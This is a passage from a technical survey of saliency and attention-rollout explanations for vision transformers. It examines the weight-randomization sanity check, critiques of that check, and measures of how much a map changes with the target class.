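where ‖vⱼ‖ is the length of the value vector and θⱼ is its angle to the output. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) pointed out, for language models, that attention weights leave out the length. *Contribution Weights* (2026) adds that they also leave out the direction. Attention weights alone measure contributions correctly only if all the value vectors have about the same length and point the same way as the output, and in the language model Llama-8B neither condition held.

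Suppose three patches have attention weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and their values are single numbers: 0.1, 2 and −1. Their contributions are then 0.06, 0.6 and −0.1. Attention ranks the first patch highest, but the second contributes ten times as much, and the third cancels part of that contribution. The calculation doesn't involve a class, so these are errors about how information is routed. The MLPs add another source of error because they can amplify or erase what a token has collected.

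Multiplying many layers also makes the rows of the rollout matrix nearly identical. Biccari and colleagues measured this with the Dobrushin coefficient, which is half the largest total absolute difference between any two rows, so it is 0 when all rows are identical. The coefficient fell from 0.17 in their 3-layer models to 0.00076 in their 11-layer models. Rollout's formula accounts for much of this, because it averages each layer's attention with the identity matrix. If all tokens in a layer attended identically, each layer would halve the differences between rows, leaving a coefficient of about 0.0005 after 11 layers. More varied attention would slow the convergence, and their models have no [CLS] token and process no images. But if a 12-layer vision transformer behaved similarly, its [CLS] row would show what reaches every token and almost nothing specific to [CLS].

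If rollout is defended as a map of routing, it need not pass the class check, but it must still pass the randomization check. A network with random weights also routes information, but training changes the queries and keys that set the attention weights, so the map should change too. A map that stayed the same would describe the image or the architecture, and could not show what this particular model learned.

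### What a user may say

*Matched-Learning-Rate Analysis of Attention Drift and Transfer Retention in Fine-Tuned CLIP* (2026) is a good model for careful wording. It treats attention heatmaps as "descriptive measurements" of how fine-tuning changes an image encoder, not as causal explanations of its decisions. By that standard, a rollout map of a sparrow that is brightest on the head and dim on the tail describes the encoder's attention but doesn't establish that the head caused its decision.

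| Statement | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| "Attention, combined across layers, links [CLS] more strongly to the head than to the tail." | The map is enough |
| "The [CLS] token gets more information from the head." | A test of how far the [CLS] vector moves without each region |
| "The head raised the score for 'sparrow'." | A test of the sparrow logit without the head |
| "The head favoured 'sparrow' over 'finch'." | The same test on both logits |

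The dim tail does not justify saying that the model ignored it, since the tail's value vectors may be long.

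## What weight randomization is meant to show, and the objections to the test

Critics and defenders of rollout can agree that a map of a trained model should depend on what the model learned. A map can look convincing without meeting this requirement. For example, an edge detector can outline a bird in a photograph by marking sharp changes in brightness, without using a model. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) noticed that the maps from some popular attribution methods looked strikingly like such outlines. They proposed two tests of whether a method's maps depend on the model at all.

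### The two tests

The parameter randomization test compares a trained model's map for an image with the map for the same image from a model whose weights are partly or wholly random. Adebayo and colleagues randomized the weights in three ways. In complete randomization, they re-initialized every weight. In cascading randomization, they re-initialized the layers cumulatively from the output to the input, making a new map at each step. In layer-by-layer randomization, they re-initialized one layer at a time and left the others as trained, which shows how much the map depends on that layer.

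In the data randomization test, the tester instead shuffles the labels of the training images and trains a second copy of the model until it gets more than 95% of the shuffled labels right. The model can do so only by memorizing individual images, and it does no better than chance on new ones. The tester then compares this model's maps with those of a model trained on the true labels. If the map of a CT scan is the same whether the model was trained on true or shuffled diagnoses, the map cannot explain how the scan relates to the correct diagnosis.

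Both tests check for invariances, which are changes to the model or data that leave a method's maps unchanged. Every method has some, and an invariance is grounds for rejecting a method only if it conflicts with the task. Someone debugging a model needs maps that depend on its weights, so a method that returns the same map for a trained and a random model is useless for debugging. Adebayo and colleagues allow that such a map might still reveal something about the architecture. If the maps are the same, we can reject the method for tasks that depend on training, but if they differ, we can't conclude that either map is right.

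### Which methods passed

For ImageNet, Adebayo and colleagues used Inception v3, a convolutional network, which they randomized in 17 steps. They also used a small convolutional network and a small MLP, trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothing).

They measured similarity in four ways. The first two were Spearman rank correlations, which rank the pixels of each map by score and correlate the two sets of ranks. One used signed scores and the other used absolute values, which treat strong evidence for and against a class alike. The third, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares the means, variances and covariance of the scores in small windows of the two maps. The fourth correlates histograms of gradients (HOG), which record the directions in which the scores change in each part of a map. To calibrate the measures, they compared real maps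 with random noise, and all four averaged within 0.005 of zero.

Most of the methods start from the gradient of the class logit with respect to each pixel.

| Method | How it makes a map | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Shows the gradient itself | Pass |
| Grad-CAM | Adds up the last convolutional layer's feature maps, each weighted by its average gradient | Pass |
| Guided Backprop | Computes the gradient but sets negative values to zero on the way back | Fail |
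| Guided Grad-CAM | Multiplies Guided Backprop by Grad-CAM | Fail |
| Gradient × input | Multiplies the gradient by the pixel values | Mixed |
| Integrated Gradients | Averages gradients between a baseline image, often black, and the real one, then multiplies by the difference between the two images | Mixed |

The maps from Guided Backprop and Guided Grad-CAM hardly changed no matter how much of the network was randomized. In one example, the Guided Backprop map for a network that estimated a child's age from a bone X-ray was virtually indistinguishable from the map for a completely random network. Sixt and colleagues' proof about long products of non-negative matrices helps explain such failures. Randomizing the top layers changes only the vector that starts the backward pass, which hardly affects the map's pattern. Sixt and colleagues add that methods using the true gradient do not converge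 in this way. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) instead interprets maps like Guided Backprop's as displaying the input information that the model uses, not as scoring how much each input mattered.

In the maps from the two mixed methods, the shape of a bird remained visible after several steps of randomization. The correlation of absolute values also stayed high, but the signed correlation fell to zero almost immediately. Both methods multiply gradients by the image, and Adebayo and colleagues found that the image's structure dominated the product even when they replaced the gradients with random numbers.

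Whether a method passes also depends on the similarity measure. On Inception v3, Grad-CAM's SSIM stayed near the top of the range, alongside the two methods that failed, so all three would have failed on SSIM alone. Grad-CAM's SSIM may have stayed high because its maps are coarse and smooth.

### Dropped signs and shared zeros

In a workshop paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues first reported that explanation methods can be insensitive to a network's weights. Sundararajan and Taly (2018) replied that, for Integrated Gradients on MNIST, the similarity between attributions before and after randomization came from how the workshop paper measured it.

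Integrated Gradients gives a score of exactly zero to every pixel that matches the baseline. Nearly 80% of an MNIST image is black, so with a black baseline those pixels score zero whatever the weights are. Take two maps of six pixels, (0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 2) and (0, 0, 0, 0, 2, 1). The last two pixels are in opposite order, so the correlation over those two pixels is −1. Over all six pixels the Spearman correlation is 0.92, because the four zeros rank lowest in both maps.

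Sundararajan and Taly recalculated the correlation over 50 images using only non-black pixels. It dropped sharply once the output layer was randomized and levelled off around 0.4. They found almost the same value, 0.424, between two maps made by multiplying the image by random numbers, so the remaining similarity came from the image. When they kept the signs, the correlation fell to zero.

The later paper added signed correlations and addressed these concerns. Rollout scores are never negative, so the objection about signs doesn't apply to them. The objection about shared structure applies more broadly, because any score that a formula fixes in advance will be the same before and after randomization.

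### Noise lowers the similarity score

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to the practice of ranking methods by how far their similarity falls. For one window of two maps A and B, SSIM is

SSIM = (2μ_A μ_B + C₁) / (μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁) × (2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂),

where μ is the mean score in the window, σ² is the variance, σ_AB is the covariance of the two maps, and C₁ and C₂ are constants that depend on the range of the scores. Binder and colleagues prove that, among maps with fixed means and a covariance that is not negative, the expected size of SSIM is smallest when the covariance is zero. It is then at most

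C₂ / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂).

For example, with variances of 0.04 and C₂ = 0.0009, the bound is about 0.01. A map of random noise has zero expected covariance with any other map, so it gets close to the best possible result without containing information about the model. Binder and colleagues prove similar results for Spearman correlation and mean squared error, so switching to either of those measures doesn't fix the problem.

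Adding noise also improves the test result of a partly informative map. Suppose a method's maps before and after randomization have a correlation of 0.6. A second method produces the same maps but adds independent noise to each, with as much variance as the map itself. The covariance stays the same and each variance doubles, so the correlation falls to 0.3. The second method looks much more sensitive to the weights, though the only difference is the added noise.

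Gradients in deep networks with ReLU units (which replace negative numbers with zero) behave much like noise from pixel to pixel. Binder and colleagues suspect that this is why gradient maps do so well on the test. If they are right, a method may pass because its maps are noisy, but noise can't explain a failure, since independent noise does not make two maps more alike.

### Top-down randomization leaves much of the model in place

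Binder and colleagues' second argument does bear on failures. Partway through a cascade, the model has a trained lower part φ and a random upper part g:

f(x) = g(φ(x), θ_R),

where θ_R stands for the random weights. If φ ignores a pixel, the pixel cannot affect f, whatever g does. A faithful map should therefore give that pixel a score near zero both before and after randomization, which makes the two maps similar.

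They illustrated this with VGG-16, a convolutional network, by keeping the layers up to the twelfth and randomizing the rest. In the LRP maps, the outline of a fish stayed prominent across five random draws, and the surface of a lake stayed unimportant.

Large activations also tend to stay influential. Suppose a neuron with random weights receives two groups of inputs, and every input in the large group is at least K times every input in the small group. If the large group's total contribution is positive, the probability that the small group's contribution exceeds it is at most

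1/2 − arctan(K/γ)/π, with γ = √(number of small inputs / number of large inputs).

For K = 10, this is about 3% when the groups are of equal size and still only about 6% when there are four times as many small inputs as large ones. Regions that strongly activate the trained layers will therefore probably dominate the map even when everything above those layers is random.

Residual connections, which Binder and colleagues call skip connections, preserve even more. When they randomized one layer near the output of ResNet-34, the logits before and after remained strongly correlated because most of the signal bypassed that layer. If randomization barely changes the model, a faithful map should also change little. A vision transformer has residual connections around both the attention block and the feed-forward block in every layer.

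*FedXCrop* (2026) reports a cascade in which these points matter. It tests two methods on a model that detects crop diseases, using 40 images of apple leaves. One method, SmoothGrad, averages gradient maps over noisy copies of the image. The table gives the Spearman correlation with the original map.

| Part randomized | Grad-CAM | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 0.39 | 0.75 |
| And the last feature block | 0.37 | 0.81 |
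| And blocks 14 to 17 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Whole network | 0.18 | 0.26 |

*FedXCrop* concludes that SmoothGrad partly fails because low-level image structure determines much of its map. But image structure is the same in every row, so if that explanation were right, the correlation should have stayed high to the end. Instead it fell to 0.26, which suggests that SmoothGrad depended mainly on trained layers below the classifier, as Binder and colleagues' argument would predict.

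Their argument explains why a faithful map should keep some similarity while part of the network is still trained. But it doesn't account for the match in the X-ray example, where every layer was random.

### Randomization and perturbation rank methods differently

Binder and colleagues also compared the randomization test with a perturbation test on 1,000 ImageNet images and three convolutional networks. In the perturbation test, they replaced the 30 highest-scoring regions of each image with blurred copies and measured how far the prediction fell. Guided Backprop and several versions of LRP clearly beat the gradient, gradient × input and Integrated Gradients on this test, but Guided Backprop did worse than those three methods on the randomization test.

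They accept that perturbation tests are imperfect. This one may also favour smooth maps, because it ranks regions by their average score, and averaging can cancel the positive and negative values of a noisy gradient map. Most ImageNet photographs are dominated by one object, so a method that outlined the object without using the model might also do well. The disagreement shows that at least one of the two tests doesn't measure faithfulness accurately, but it doesn't show which.

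### The result depends on the task and the model

The digit is the only object in an MNIST image. A good map of a trained network should highlight the digit, and a map of a random network may do so too, because even random layers respond to strokes and edges. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that similar maps may therefore result from the task rather than from a fault in the method.

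They describe this as confounding. The task T determines both which trained model M_t we have and which images x we test, so the effect of the model on the map S has to be calculated with the task held fixed:

Λ(x) = Σ_t (S(x; M_t) − S(x; M′)) × Pr(T = t | X = x),

where M′ is the random model. The original test includes only natural tasks in this sum. Yona and Greenfeld add artificial ones, in which a trained model should look somewhere that a random model would not.

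In one task, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to tell whole digits from halves. For the same whole digit, the trained network's Guided Backprop map differed clearly from a random network's. In another, they placed two small ImageNet pictures side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and let only one determine the label. After training, the Guided Backprop map covered just the espresso, while a random network's map covered both pictures. The plain gradient map behaved the same way, so both methods passed.

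These results come from example maps, without similarity scores. They show that Guided Backprop can depend on the weights, so it is not merely an edge detector. But on ordinary photographs, a user may still be unable to tell a trained network from a random one by its maps, so the results do not show that the method is safe to use there. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that a carefully designed version of the test "may be too weak" to distinguish between existing methods.

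Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, tested Integrated Gradients on image and text models, with and without its final multiplication by the difference between the input and the baseline. On Inception, an image model, leaving out this step roughly halved the SSIM between the original and randomized maps. On BERT, a language model they had trained to judge sentiment, randomization changed the attributions from both versions so much that their median cosine similarity to the originals was close to zero.

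The two experiments differ in more than their use of text and images. For text, Kokhlikyan and colleagues summed the scores of all the numbers representing a word, so positive and negative values could cancel. The similarity measures also differed. On the images, Spearman correlation fell to about zero for both versions as soon as the last layer was random, even though SSIM still separated them. Whether Integrated Gradients passes can therefore depend on the measure, even when the model and images stay the same.

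### Smooth and Efficient MPRT

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the test, which they call the Model Parameter Randomisation Test (MPRT). They first compared randomizing layers from the output with randomizing them from the input, on VGG-16 and ResNet-18. In both orders, accuracy on ImageNet fell to chance after the first randomized layer. The maps changed faster when randomization started at the input, and maps from methods that had seemed almost unaffected in the usual output-first order, including Guided Backprop, changed clearly. The ranking of the methods changed only slightly.

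Their first repair, Smooth MPRT, averages out the noise before comparing maps:

1. Make N copies of the image and add a little random noise to each.
2. Make a map of every copy with the trained model and average the maps.
3. Do the same with the randomized model.
4. Calculate the SSIM between the two averages.

The results stabilized at about N = 50. Averaging raised the similarity scores of the gradient-based methods most and barely affected Guided Backprop, which supports the claim that noise had been helping gradients. But the largest difference in SSIM between methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18, so the noise that averaging removes explains little of the gap.

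Efficient MPRT drops the comparison between maps altogether. It randomizes the whole network at once, which avoids the question of layer order, and asks whether the map becomes more complex. The tester sorts a map's scores into 100 bins, finds the share pᵢ of scores in each bin and calculates the entropy

ξ = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ.

The result is the relative increase from the trained model's map to the random model's map:

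(ξ_random − ξ_trained) / ξ_trained.

Suppose there are four bins, and 90% of the trained model's scores fall in one and 10% in another. The entropy is 0.33. If the random model's scores are spread evenly over all four bins, the entropy is 1.39 and the result is about 3.3. A method that returns pure noise has about the same entropy for both models, so it scores near zero and no longer gets a top result.

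Under Efficient MPRT, Guided Backprop moved above the gradient and SmoothGrad in the ranking, and none of the ten methods was best on every model and dataset. Random maps ranked lower than under the original test, but LRP, Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad sometimes ranked slightly below them.

The entropy formula ignores where the scores are, which is a weakness for heatmaps in particular. If randomization moved a bright spot from the dog to the wall behind it without changing the set of scores, the result would be zero even though the map had changed. If the map became perfectly flat, its entropy would be zero and the result would be −1, which would count as a bad failure under Efficient MPRT.

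Hedström and colleagues then measured the reliability of the original test and its two repaired versions. A reliable test should give stable results after a tiny disturbance to the image or model and different results after a large one. They scored this from 0 to 1 in 16 combinations of model, dataset and set of attribution methods. Either Efficient MPRT or Smooth MPRT scored highest in every combination, but the gains were small. The average scores were 0.65 for Efficient MPRT, 0.62 for Smooth MPRT and 0.61 for the original, and many of the differences between versions were within the measured variation.

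### What the test can still establish

None of these critics disputes that a map should depend on the model's weights. Binder and colleagues recommend using the similarity score only to check whether randomization changes a map at all, not to choose between methods that pass. Hedström and colleagues found that every method they tested, including Guided Backprop, passed by that standard. Adebayo and colleagues had seen no change in Guided Backprop's maps on their own networks, so a method that fails on some models and images may pass on others.

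Researchers still use the test, mostly in a more limited role. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) reports it alongside localization and deletion scores because a method can do well on both while being largely independent of the model. *Playing the network backward* (2026) compares maps after full randomization and omits SSIM, citing Binder and colleagues. Sarpong and Commey (2026) include a randomization check in the ten-item reporting checklist in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. They advise against using a largely insensitive method alone to support strong claims about a model's reasoning.

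A failure also applies only to the layers that the tester randomized. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) re-initializes the last three layers of VGG-16 and finds that maps from one method, SplitLRP, stay almost identical, with a Spearman correlation of about 1.00. This shows that SplitLRP is insensitive to those three layers, but not whether its maps depend on the layers below. The same caution applies to rollout, whose maps cannot change when only the classifier head is randomized.

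## How much the maps change when the target class changes

Class discrimination is how much, and how correctly, a map changes with the target class. Rollout gives one map per image regardless of the target class, so its score must be zero. The measurements are still useful because they show which methods respond to the class they are given, and how much a map loses by not responding.

### Measuring whether a map changes correctly

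Random Logit, the simplest test, makes one map for the true class and one for a randomly chosen class, then calculates their structural similarity (SSIM), where lower is better. *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (2025) uses it only as a sanity check, not as a measure of faithfulness. This is sensible because a low SSIM shows that the two maps differ but not that either is right. Noise also lowers SSIM, as Binder and colleagues showed for the randomization test.

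Brocki, Binda and Chung avoid this problem in *Class-Discriminative Attention Maps for Vision Transformers* by checking both maps against the model. They take an image with two labelled objects, such as a tench (a fish) and a golden retriever, and make a map for each class. They then track the tench logit while masking pixels in the order given by the tench map, once from the highest score down and once from the lowest score up. The area between the two curves is the map's fidelity. Next they repeat the procedure with the retriever map, still tracking the tench logit. The measure is

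class discrimination = fidelity of the right-class map − fidelity of the wrong-class map.

In the earlier example, the dog patch adds 0.6 to the "dog" logit and the cat patch subtracts 0.4. Because there are only two patches, only the logit after the first removal matters.

| Map that sets the order | "Dog" logit without the top patch | "Dog" logit without the bottom patch | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
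| Contributions to "dog" (+0.6, −0.4) | −0.4 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Contributions to "cat" (−0.6, +0.4) | 0.6 | −0.4 | −1.0 |
| Attention (0.6, 0.4), for either class | −0.4 | 0.6 | 1.0 |

The exact contributions have a class discrimination of 1.0 − (−1.0) = 2.0, and attention has 1.0 − 1.0 = 0. Attention still explains "dog" as well as the exact contributions do, because it happens to rank the patches in the right order. The same order would give a fidelity of −1.0 for "cat".

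### Photographs with two labelled objects

Brocki and colleagues applied the measure to 1,000 ImageNet photographs that contain more than one labelled object. They left out pairs of labels that describe the same thing, such as "notebook" and "laptop". Their model was ViT-S/8, a small vision transformer with 8-pixel patches, pretrained with DINO, which uses no labels. They froze it and trained only a linear classifier head, which reached 77.0% accuracy. The class labels therefore had no influence on the attention weights. They masked pixels by replacing them with blurred copies.

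A second test, box sensitivity, perturbs a square at a random position, 100 times for each image and box size, and correlates the total score inside the square with the change in the logit. The class discrimination version again subtracts the wrong-class result from the right-class result.

Their own method, class-discriminative attention maps (CDAM), starts from the tokens that enter the last attention layer. If T_ij is entry j of token i, the token's score for class c is

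S_i,c = Σⱼ T_ij × ∂logit_c/∂T_ij.

This is a linear estimate of how much the token contributes to the logit, and it can be negative. Smooth CDAM averages the scores over 50 noisy copies of the tokens.

| Map | Fidelity, right class | Fidelity, wrong class | Class discrimination | Class discrimination (boxes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last-layer attention | 393 | 393 | 0 | −0.2 |
| Partial LRP | 348 | 345 | 3 | 0.0 |
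| SmoothGrad | −4 | 7 | −11 | −0.1 |
| Gradient-weighted rollout | 643 | 350 | 293 | 6.6 |
| Gradient × input | 439 | 6 | 433 | 3.4 |
| Integrated Gradients | 574 | 34 | 540 | 7.6 |
| Grad-CAM | 643 | −38 | 681 | 9.4 |
| CDAM | 632 | −107 | 739 | 14.6 |
| Smooth CDAM | 827 | 4 | 823 | 13.4 |

(The wrong-class column is the first column minus the third. Brocki and colleagues call gradient-weighted rollout "relevance propagation".)

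Last-layer attention has a class discrimination of zero, but its fidelity is 393, about 60% of what gradient-weighted rollout achieves. This is probably because attention separates objects from background. Masking the background first leaves both objects visible, which keeps both logits high. A map can therefore score fairly well on an ordinary perturbation test without distinguishing the fish from the dog.

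Partial LRP takes a target class as input, but its maps hardly change when the class does. SmoothGrad's discrimination score is also near zero, but so is its fidelity for the correct class, which means its maps are inaccurate on this model. A low discrimination score can therefore mean either that a method ignores the target class or that its maps are inaccurate, and ordinary fidelity is needed to tell which.

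Gradient-weighted rollout produces maps that change with the target class, but maps computed for the wrong class keep more than half of the fidelity. Clipping negative values may be part of the cause, because it prevents the method from ranking the other object below the background. CDAM keeps the signs, and its wrong-class fidelity is negative, so the wrong-class map partly reverses the correct ranking. Brocki and colleagues suggest that evidence for one object often counts against the other.

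These results come from the developers of CDAM, who chose the noise level for SmoothGrad and Smooth CDAM on a separate set of 200 images. CDAM explains only the last layer and the head, so, like last-layer attention, it scores tokens that earlier layers have already mixed together. On 1,000 randomly chosen ImageNet photographs, gradient-weighted rollout had the highest fidelity of all the methods, ahead of Smooth CDAM, so the method whose map responds best to a change of class is not necessarily the most faithful on ordinary photographs.

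The comparison leaves out full rollout, so we don't know its ordinary fidelity on these images.

### The predicted class and the true class

Chefer and colleagues had earlier tried a weaker version of the class check on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. They made one map for ViT-Base's predicted class and another for the true class, then masked between 10% and 90% of the pixels and recorded the model's accuracy. The table gives the areas under the accuracy curves, in percent.

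| Map | Lowest scores removed first (higher is better): predicted / true | Highest scores removed first (lower is better): predicted / true |
|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 53.1 / not tested | 20.05 / not tested |
| Partial LRP | 50.49 / 50.49 | 19.64 / 19.64 |
| LRP | 43.49 / 43.49 | 41.94 / 41.93 |
| Grad-CAM | 41.52 / 42.02 | 34.06 / 33.56 |
| Chefer and colleagues' method | 54.16 / 55.04 | 17.03 / 16.04 |

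Chefer and colleagues left rollout and last-layer attention out of the true-class test because these methods produce the same map for every target class. Partial LRP's maps are also effectively constant, since its scores for the predicted and true classes agree to two decimal places.

Their own method improves by about one point when it explains the true class instead of the predicted class. The two maps are identical whenever the model is right, so the whole improvement must come from the images that the model gets wrong. This makes the test insensitive, and a small difference is compatible with a large response to the class.

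Rollout comes within about one point of the best method in the first test and three in the second, and it easily beats Grad-CAM in both. When Chefer and colleagues replaced the gradients in their method with attention weights, its results worsened by only 1.3 points in the first test and 1.2 in the second. On photographs that mostly show one main object, class information seems to account for a small part of the score.

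Grad-CAM does much worse here than in Brocki and colleagues' experiment, where it matched gradient-weighted rollout on ordinary fidelity. However, Chefer and colleagues applied Grad-CAM to the [CLS] attention of the last layer, while Brocki and colleagues used a version that works on the outputs of the final attention layer, so neither result necessarily applies to Grad-CAM in general.

### Scenes with several objects

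If rollout loses little on single-object photographs, it should lose more when a second object competes for the map. Su and Luo tested this in March 2026, in *What Helps—and What Hurts*, where they introduce a method called BiCAM. For each of the last eight layers of ViT-Base and each head h, BiCAM gives patch i the score

attention weight of patch i × (value vector of patch i · gradient of the class logit),

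where the gradient is taken at the head's output for [CLS]. It adds the scores over heads and layers without removing negative values.

Su and Luo scored each map by subtracting its highest-first area from its lowest-first area. They did this on ImageNet and on two-class scenes from VOC and COCO, which are collections of everyday photographs with labelled objects. AGCAM, one of the comparison methods, weights attention by class gradients.

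| Map | ImageNet | VOC, two classes | COCO, two classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| Chefer and colleagues' method | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| AGCAM | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.41 |
| BiCAM | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.44 |

Rollout's score falls in the two-class scenes, while the scores of the three methods that use the class all rise. Most of the gap on VOC comes from highest-first removal. The area is 0.71 with rollout's order and 0.47 with BiCAM's, so the patches that rollout ranks highest are often patches the model does not need. We would expect this if part of rollout's map covers the other object.

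We would also expect this if rollout were a poor map of cluttered scenes. Su and Luo do not say how they chose the target class in a two-class scene, and they do not report a wrong-class score to subtract. Besides using the class, BiCAM differs from rollout by including the value vectors and skipping the first four layers. The layer choice probably explains little of the gap, because a version of BiCAM with all twelve layers scored 0.47 on VOC, slightly above the published setting. The value vectors could explain more, but Su and Luo did not test a version without them.

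Ayyar and colleagues make a cleaner comparison, between two versions of one method. Their Rollout Feature Explanation Method (RFEM) runs rollout separately for each head, keeps only the entries well above that head's average, and combines the heads. RFEM-Class first multiplies every attention weight by its gradient for the target class, then follows the same steps. Each score below is again the lowest-first area minus the highest-first area, but on a different scale from Su and Luo's.

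| Dataset | RFEM | RFEM-Class |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 8.05 | 8.33 |
| MexCulture (photographs of buildings) | 0.64 | 0.92 |
| SALICON (scenes with several objects) | 0.075 | 0.30 |

In relative terms, the gradient helps least on ImageNet and most on the crowded scenes of SALICON. But on the same SALICON images, the insertion scores are identical (0.518) and the deletion scores are nearly so (0.323 for RFEM and 0.321 for RFEM-Class). If class information made the map four times as faithful, some of that gain should also appear in these scores. Ayyar and colleagues did not switch the target class either, so their results concern how much class information helps to explain one class.

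### Subtracting the other classes

Two class maps may look alike because the logits share a component that has no effect on the model's choice. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) points out that adding any function g(x) to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, because the softmax cancels it. But the gradient of every logit gains the same term, ∇g. If that term is large, the gradient maps for "zebra" and "elephant" will be almost the same, even if the model distinguishes the two animals well.

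Contrastive maps subtract the part that the maps for different classes share. *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* (2018) applied this to LRP, whose maps tend not to depend on the target class, for reasons Sixt and colleagues later explained. On a photograph of a zebra and an elephant, LRP marked both animals for either class, while the contrastive version marked only the animal that matched the target class.

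In 2022 Wang and Wang proposed a version that weights the other classes by how strongly they compete. If φ_t is the original map for target class t and p_s is the probability of class s, the contrastive map is

φ_t − Σ_{s≠t} α_s φ_s, with α_s = p_s / (1 − p_t).

The weights α_s add up to 1, so a term that is the same in every φ cancels exactly. For gradient maps, the result is proportional to the gradient of the probability p_t.

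In *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"*, Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge repeated the original paper's experiments. They used VGG-16, a convolutional network, on bird photographs where the second most likely species had a probability above 10%. The original maps for the top two species differed mainly in intensity, while the contrastive maps were almost complementary.

They then kept only the regions with positive scores for one species, blurred the rest, and measured that species' share of the top two's combined probability. With Grad-CAM, keeping the regions that the original map marked as positive raised the second species' share from 0.288 to 0.461, while using the contrastive map raised it to 0.759. The first species' share rose from 0.712 to 0.747 with the original map and to 0.858 with the contrastive one.

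Eriksson and colleagues say this outcome is expected, because the contrastive map follows the gradient of the same probability that the test measures. The advantage also depends on the second species being a close rival. When the second species had a probability below 10%, the probability of the first species was 0.981 with the regions marked as positive for it by the original map and 0.979 with those marked by the contrastive map.

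On a vision transformer, most of the Grad-CAM maps seemed unrelated to the image. Gradient-weighted rollout worked better. In a photograph of food, it highlighted rice for one class and noodles for another. The evidence for transformers consists of example pictures, with no scores.

Subtraction can also create differences that mean little. The 2018 contrastive LRP paper acknowledges that its maps are always class-discriminative "but not necessarily semantically meaningful for every class". The same concern applies to *CASE* (Williamson, Ji and Dwyer, 2025), which takes the gradient for the target class and removes the component along the average gradient of the classes most often confused with that class.

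Williamson and colleagues test class sensitivity by taking the top 5% of pixels in the maps for the model's two most likely classes and checking whether the median overlap is significantly below 50%. Most of the five Grad-CAM-style methods they tried on convolutional networks failed, and CASE had consistently lower overlap. But CASE removes what the classes share, so its lower overlap is partly a result of its design. Their masking test is better evidence that the remaining regions matter, because masking the regions CASE highlighted lowered the model's confidence about as much as masking those highlighted by the other methods.

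### When the maps should be similar

Williamson and colleagues used photographs with a single label. The model's top two classes for such a photograph may be "tiger shark" and "great white shark". The evidence for both is on the same shark, so faithful maps for the two classes could overlap heavily and fail the test. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025), a study of satellite and aerial images, raises a similar problem with Random Logit. If a third class in the image influences both the target and the comparison class, both maps may correctly highlight that third class.

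A vision transformer may use one object as evidence for another. *T-TAME* (Ntrougkas, Gkalelis and Mezaris, 2024) trains a small add-on network that reads a classifier's internal features and produces a map for each class. In one test, the photograph showed an Ibizan Podenco and a collie. For two convolutional networks, each breed's map highlighted that dog and marked the other as evidence against that breed. For ViT-Base, both maps highlighted both dogs and differed only in intensity.

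Ntrougkas and colleagues take this as a sign that the transformer interprets images more globally, and suggest that ImageNet photographs with one animal may be more likely to contain others. If so, the second dog raises the score for "collie", and a map that left it out would be wrong. But this is one photograph, and the maps come from a trained add-on that could have failed to separate the dogs. Ntrougkas and colleagues do not report masking the Podenco and measuring the "collie" logit, which would help decide between the explanations.

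Brocki and colleagues' measure handles this case better than an overlap test because it checks the maps against the model's behavior. If both dogs support both classes, the right-class and wrong-class maps will have similar fidelity, and the low score will correctly describe the model. But we still can't tell from the score alone whether the method or the model caused it.

A two-class model poses a more basic difficulty. In the dog-and-cat example, the two logits are exact opposites (+0.2 and −0.2), and so are each patch's contributions to them.

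| Kind of map | "Dog" | "Cat" |
|---|---|---|
| Signed contributions | (+0.6, −0.4) | (−0.6, +0.4) |
| Size of contributions, sign dropped | (0.6, 0.4) | (0.6, 0.4) |
| Positive contributions only | (0.6, 0) | (0, 0.4) |

An unsigned map of how much each patch matters should be identical for the two classes, so it would score zero on class discrimination even though it gives the size of every contribution correctly. The positive-only maps do not overlap at all, so they would look perfectly class-discriminative even though each omits half of the evidence. The check works as intended only for signed maps, where the correct result is a complete reversal of sign.

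This can happen even when the logits are not exact opposites. The two probabilities in any two-class model, such as the one for Abnar and Zuidema's verb task, sum to one, so their gradients have equal size and opposite sign.

Brocki and colleagues trained a model of this kind, a vision transformer, to classify 854 images of lung nodules as benign or malignant, and it reached 85% accuracy. They note as a weakness that its attention maps almost always focused on the nodule, whatever the diagnosis. But a doctor would look at the nodule for signs of either diagnosis, and the model may too. The attention maps don't show which diagnosis each part of the image supports. The CDAM maps of the same model do, by marking some parts as pushing the model towards "malignant" and others as pushing it away.

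## What happens to the maps when the weights are randomized

Rollout's formula determines the result of the class check but not the result of the randomization check. How much a rollout map appears to change depends on which parameters the tester replaces, how they draw the random values, and how they measure similarity.

### Which weights can change a rollout map

Before computing attention, each layer normalizes its token vectors. It shifts and rescales each vector's entries to mean 0 and variance 1, then applies learned gains and offsets. If X holds the token vectors entering a layer and N is this normalization, the queries and keys are

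Q = N(X)W_Q and K = N(X)W_K.

Rollout uses softmax(QKᵀ / √d) from every layer, so only W_Q, W_K and the weights inside N affect it directly. The value matrices, output projections and MLPs affect it only by changing the X that later layers receive.

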